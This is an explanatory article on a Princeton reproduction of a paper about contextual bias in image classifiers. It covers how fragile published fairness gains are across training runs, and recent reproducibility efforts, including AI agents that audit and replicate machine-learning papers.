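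The UnRel result is narrower still. It covers 198 images of cars, 11 of buses and 12 of skateboards, and the three categories count equally:

| Method | Mean | Skateboard | Car | Bus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature-split | 49.9 | 36.7 | 70.8 | 42.2 |
| Image deletion | 48.6 | 24.3 | 71.6 | 50.0 |
| CAM-based | 46.8 | 28.2 | 72.0 | 40.2 |
| Standard | 43.0 | 14.5 | 70.0 | 44.4 |

Feature-split gained 22.2 points on skateboards and 0.8 on cars, and lost 2.2 on buses. Almost all of its improvement therefore comes from 12 photographs of skateboards. Singh and colleagues took their UnRel scores as clear evidence that both methods had overcome contextual bias, but 12 photographs are too few to support that conclusion.

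Kim and colleagues wrote that image deletion had the highest UnRel score, followed by feature-split. But feature-split has the highest score in their tables, and the means there match the per-category scores, so the error is probably in the text. However, image deletion was the only method in the report that improved on the standard model in all three categories.

### Weight similarity and heat maps

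Singh and colleagues offered two kinds of evidence that their methods change what the network relies on. One was the cosine similarity between W_o and W_s, the two halves of the classifier's weights. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Singh and colleagues took a lower similarity to mean that the halves capture different information and that b depends less on c.

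| Dataset and source | Standard | CAM-based | Feature-split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-Stuff, original | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| COCO-Stuff, report | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| DeepFashion, report | 0.12 | – | 0.05 |
| AwA, report | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |

The order on COCO-Stuff is the same in both papers, but the values are quite different. Kim and colleagues accepted the interpretation for feature-split but saw no reason for the CAM-based method to lower the similarity, since nothing in it encourages the two halves to differ.

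Kim and colleagues compared W_o with W_s, as the text of the original paper describes. But the paper may have reported a comparison of the weights for b with the weights for c, which is what the caption of its table describes. The caption's version would make more sense. If a classifier uses the same features to recognise skis and people, the two sets of weights will be similar, and penalising overlap between the heat maps for skis and people should make the weights less similar.

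A low similarity between W_o and W_s is poor evidence that the two halves have learned different things. The halves contain different features in an arbitrary order, so the calculation pairs each feature with an unrelated one, and the result depends largely on how far the average weight is from zero.

The original paper also used heat maps as evidence. In its examples, the standard model's map for a skateboard covers the rider, the CAM-based map covers the skateboard, and the feature-split map covers both the skateboard and some of the context. Kim and colleagues did not know which photographs the paper had used, so they looked for similar ones. In the main text they report general agreement with the original results and show examples with a skateboard and a microwave. They also confirmed that maps made from W_o tend to highlight the object, while those made from W_s tend to highlight the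 context.

In most of the examples in the Princeton study's appendix, the contrast between the feature-split and CAM-based maps was less clear than in the original paper. The CAM-based maps also differed only slightly from the standard model's, even for images that the CAM-based model got right and the standard model got wrong.

Stronger regularisation could explain the resemblance, so the reason for the CAM-based gains is uncertain. The method is supposed to work by moving the classifier's attention away from the context, yet its scores improved in cases where the maps hardly changed. A few chosen photographs can't show why the scores improved, and neither team reported how much the maps overlapped across the whole test set.

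## What the report says about reproducibility, and what follows for fairness research

### Four months of rebuilding

Kim and colleagues at Princeton spent about four months on the project, two writing code for all ten methods and two running the experiments and refining the code. They found the original paper clearly written and its reasoning easy to follow, but they still needed more than a month to settle how to process the data and train the standard model before they could move on to the methods for reducing bias.

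The datasets caused some of the difficulty. COCO-Stuff uses the 2017 release of the COCO photographs, but Singh and colleagues had divided the images as in the 2014 release, so Kim and colleagues had to match the labels across the two. The original Animals with Attributes images were no longer available because of copyright restrictions. Kim and colleagues used the replacement, AwA2, and Singh and colleagues confirmed that they had done the same.

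Singh and colleagues gave other details only by email. They had trained with a momentum of 0.9, a setting that carries part of each update to the network into the next. They had tested the model from the last pass through the training images rather than choosing the best one along the way, and had cleaned the list of DeepFashion pairs by hand.

The choice of pass affected the exclusive score. To check this, Kim and colleagues trained the standard model on four fifths of the COCO-Stuff training images. The model with the lowest loss on the remaining fifth came from pass 36 and scored 22.0 on exclusive test images, while the model from pass 100 scored 22.9. The earlier model was slightly ahead on co-occurring images (64.0 against 63.8) and on the 60 object categories outside the biased list (71.8 against 71.4), so someone who looked only at those two scores would have picked the model that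 was worse at recognising objects out of context.

The original paper also doesn't specify how to crop the test images. Kim and colleagues tried two common methods and kept the one that gave better scores and came closer to the published results. This was a sensible guess, but it makes the standard model's agreement with the original results slightly weaker evidence, because they chose the method partly for that agreement.

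Feature-split was the only method whose implementation the two teams discussed in detail. Kim and colleagues built the others from their own reading of the paper, asking only about particular settings. Feature-split matched its published gain on COCO-Stuff without retuning, unlike the CAM-based method. This is consistent with the details missing from the paper having mattered, though feature-split's results on AwA did not reproduce.

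### Advice to authors and reproducers

Kim and colleagues wrote that the original code, or failing that a README file listing the design decisions, would have made their work easier. Such a list could have covered momentum, the choice of pass and the hand-cleaned pairs in a few lines. It might not have helped with the CAM-based method. The two teams may have scaled their heat maps differently, and if the original authors never thought of the scaling as a decision, they would not have listed it, and only the code would have revealed it.

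Kim and colleagues recommend that others who reproduce papers write a plan at the start, as the challenge required, because the order in which a paper presents its experiments may not be the order in which to run them. They also recommend contacting the original authors early and monitoring training in as many ways as possible. The team looked at how the heat maps changed during training and plotted each loss term separately, and both helped locate problems. The total loss alone can hide a failure such as the drifting heat maps.

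### From objects to people

Kim and colleagues tested the recognition of objects, clothing and animal attributes, and they do not discuss fairness research as a field. "Person" is the context in many of the pairs, but no test compares demographic groups, such as women and men or different ethnic groups. They cite a 2017 paper on gender bias amplification by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, but only as an example of measuring bias by counting how often labels occur together.

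Singh and colleagues drew the connection to fairness more directly, citing research in which models had learned to associate ethnicity with certain sports and gender with profession. They described such mistakes as far more serious than their own examples from clothing and kitchens, but used these cases as motivation and did not test their methods on them.

Any lesson for fairness research has to be inferred from the report. A bias correction has to be tested on rare cases, since an ordinary model already handles the common ones. Scores on rare cases are fragile because they may depend on a handful of images and on choices that the paper leaves out. Corrections for demographic bias often have the same form: a label, a feature that usually accompanies it, and a small set of cases where it does not. If a model learns hair colour from photographs in which nearly all the blond people are women,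 then blond men are the rare cases, like skis photographed without a skier. Published gains in fairness are therefore likely to be fragile too.

The comparison with demographic groups is the weakest part of this argument. Researchers usually fix demographic groups in advance, which removes one source of disagreement, whereas the biased pairs depend on the classifier used to find them. Demographic groups are also often much larger than nine photographs, but size is less of a safeguard because many fairness tests also divide each group by the correct answer. A dataset with thousands of men may have few blond men. Many fairness scores measure the difference between two groups, so an unstable result for either group makes the score unstable.

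### How stable fairness results are

Within a few months of the Princeton report, direct tests of fairness methods had found instability. Qian, Pham and colleagues studied 22 bias corrections and five baselines in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021). They repeated training runs with the same network, data, settings, software, hardware and random seed, and fairness still varied by up to 12.6 per cent. The software does not carry out its calculations identically each time, and small differences can grow during training.

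In a later poster on this work, Qian (2022) gave an example in which a model's measured bias was 17.9 per cent in one run and 20.4 per cent when the team repeated it. Under a threshold of 20 per cent, which featured in one US legal case, the model would have passed the first time and failed the second. Fairness varied more with a bias correction than without it in 53 of 154 experiments, and 15 of the 22 correction techniques worsened at least one measure of bias.

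Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, looked for the cause of such variation. They worked mainly with census data on income and measured how much a model's error rates differed between women and men. A network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the data usually both change at random from one training run to the next. The team trained 50 models with both changing, 50 with only the starting weights changing and 50 with only the order changing. Fairness varied as much when only the order changed as when both did, and far less when only the starting weights changed.

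Their explanation is that a model's predictions are less certain for under-represented groups, so the most recent updates can easily change them. Overall accuracy had settled before pass 100, but fairness kept shifting from one pass to the next until training stopped at pass 300. In this setting, testing the model from the last pass, as Singh and colleagues did, would give a fairness score that could have been quite different after another pass. A researcher could even make the model look fair by choosing the data order for a single pass.

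These results weaken the objection about group size, since women and men are both large groups that the researchers fixed in advance. However, Ganesh and colleagues used small networks with one hidden layer, and the amount of variation may differ in larger ones. For anyone who cannot do many training runs, they suggested measuring how much fairness varies across the later passes of a single run.

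A more recent comparison shows that some differences between methods are too large to be noise. In *VB-Mitigator* (January 2026), Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues complained that researchers studying visual bias each choose their own datasets and measures, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare. They put 12 correction methods into one public software library and trained each with five random seeds. Their main score is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. A group is a combination of attributes, such as blond men. The table shows results for six of the methods, with the spread across seeds.

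| Method | Given labels for the biasing feature | CelebA: hair colour, biased by gender | Waterbirds: bird type, biased by background | UrbanCars: car type, biased by background and a nearby object |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BAdd | yes | 89.0 ± 2.1 | 94.0 ± 0.4 | 84.6 ± 1.4 |
| Domain Independent | yes | 84.9 ± 1.8 | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 86.1 ± 0.4 |
| EnD | yes | 54.6 ± 4.0 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 47.5 ± 2.3 |
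| MAVias | no | 84.9 ± 0.8 | 95.9 ± 0.2 | 80.8 ± 0.9 |
| Debian | no | 49.2 ± 13.0 | 94.7 ± 0.5 | 49.0 ± 2.0 |
| SoftCon | no | 34.3 ± 13.8 | 47.0 ± 6.2 | 34.7 ± 2.8 |

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the gap between BAdd and EnD is many times the spread of either, so no plausible rerun would reverse their order. But Debian's spread of 13 points means a single run could have made it look much better or worse than it is. Average accuracy across the groups varied less, by at most 3.2 points for any of the 12 methods. As in the experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, the instability is mostly in the groups that fairness tests are meant to examine.

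The scores also suggest that some tests with objects can help predict how methods will perform on gender bias. The 12 methods rank in a very similar order on CelebA, which involves gender, and UrbanCars, where the bias comes partly from an object that tends to appear with each type of car. The rank correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Waterbirds is a much weaker predictor of CelebA results, with a rank correlation of about 0.22. Ten of the methods scored between 90.9 and 95.9 on Waterbirds, but their CelebA scores ranged from 49.2 to 89.0.

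So a method's success against contextual bias can predict its success against gender bias, at least when the test is hard enough to reveal differences between the methods. This is encouraging for applying the Princeton findings to fairness, but the evidence comes from only three datasets, and the 12 methods tested included neither the CAM-based method nor feature-split.

Sarridis and colleagues also give no scores for an uncorrected model, so their comparison ranks the corrections without showing how much any of them helped. Where a method's original paper recommended settings specific to that method, they used those settings. As with the CAM-based method, published settings may not work as well in new code, which could explain some of the low scores.

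These studies support a narrower inference than the one above. An improvement of a point or two in a fairness score from one training run deserves little confidence. A difference of 30 points across five runs deserves more, though even that may partly reflect the settings.

### Reproduction in 2025 and 2026

Kim and colleagues wrote their report for a challenge that has since become an official track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires a study to first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The organisers welcome confirmations of earlier results as much as failures to reproduce them, which matters because publishing only failures gives a field a distorted picture. They strongly recommend sharing code but do not require it.

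The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists sixteen papers on the programme for 10 December 2026 in Sydney. Four re-test methods concerned with fairness or visual bias. One covers FairDICE, a method for balancing several objectives fairly, and another covers B2T, which searches for visual biases using keywords from automatically written captions. The other two examine a fairness method called FACTER. It is unusual for two teams to check the same method, although these teams share an author and so are not fully independent.

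Missing code is a smaller problem than it was for the Princeton team, but incomplete code is common. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, was the track's best paper. It used an AI agent to compare 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers with their code. Of these, 87 had released code. Only 8 per cent of papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced.

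The agent also reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code and differences between a paper's description and its code. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7 per cent to be wrong. Kim and colleagues had asked for code or a list of design decisions. These results suggest that authors should provide both, since a list would help readers notice when the code differs from it.

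AI agents have also begun to rerun the experiments themselves. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model trained to replicate papers with the help of coding agents. It outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. Hughes notes that replication typically reveals details the original left unspecified, as the Princeton team also found.

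Participants in Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026), a public challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August, used coding agents to test papers from another large conference, ICML, claim by claim. An automated judge checked the published records, and one prize was for the best negative result. *Reproducing ICML 2026*, Hugging Face's instructions for agents, says that many papers come without code and requires an independent attempt at those. Agents must label small-scale substitutes as "toy" experiments and may not present them as full reproductions.

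The instructions direct an agent to the paper, its project page and any public code. An agent working only from the 2020 paper would have lacked the details that Singh and colleagues sent by email. The instructions also call for at least one substantial experiment per claim where feasible. One run may be enough to check a large effect, but a fairness score that can vary from 17.9 to 20.4 per cent between identical runs needs several.
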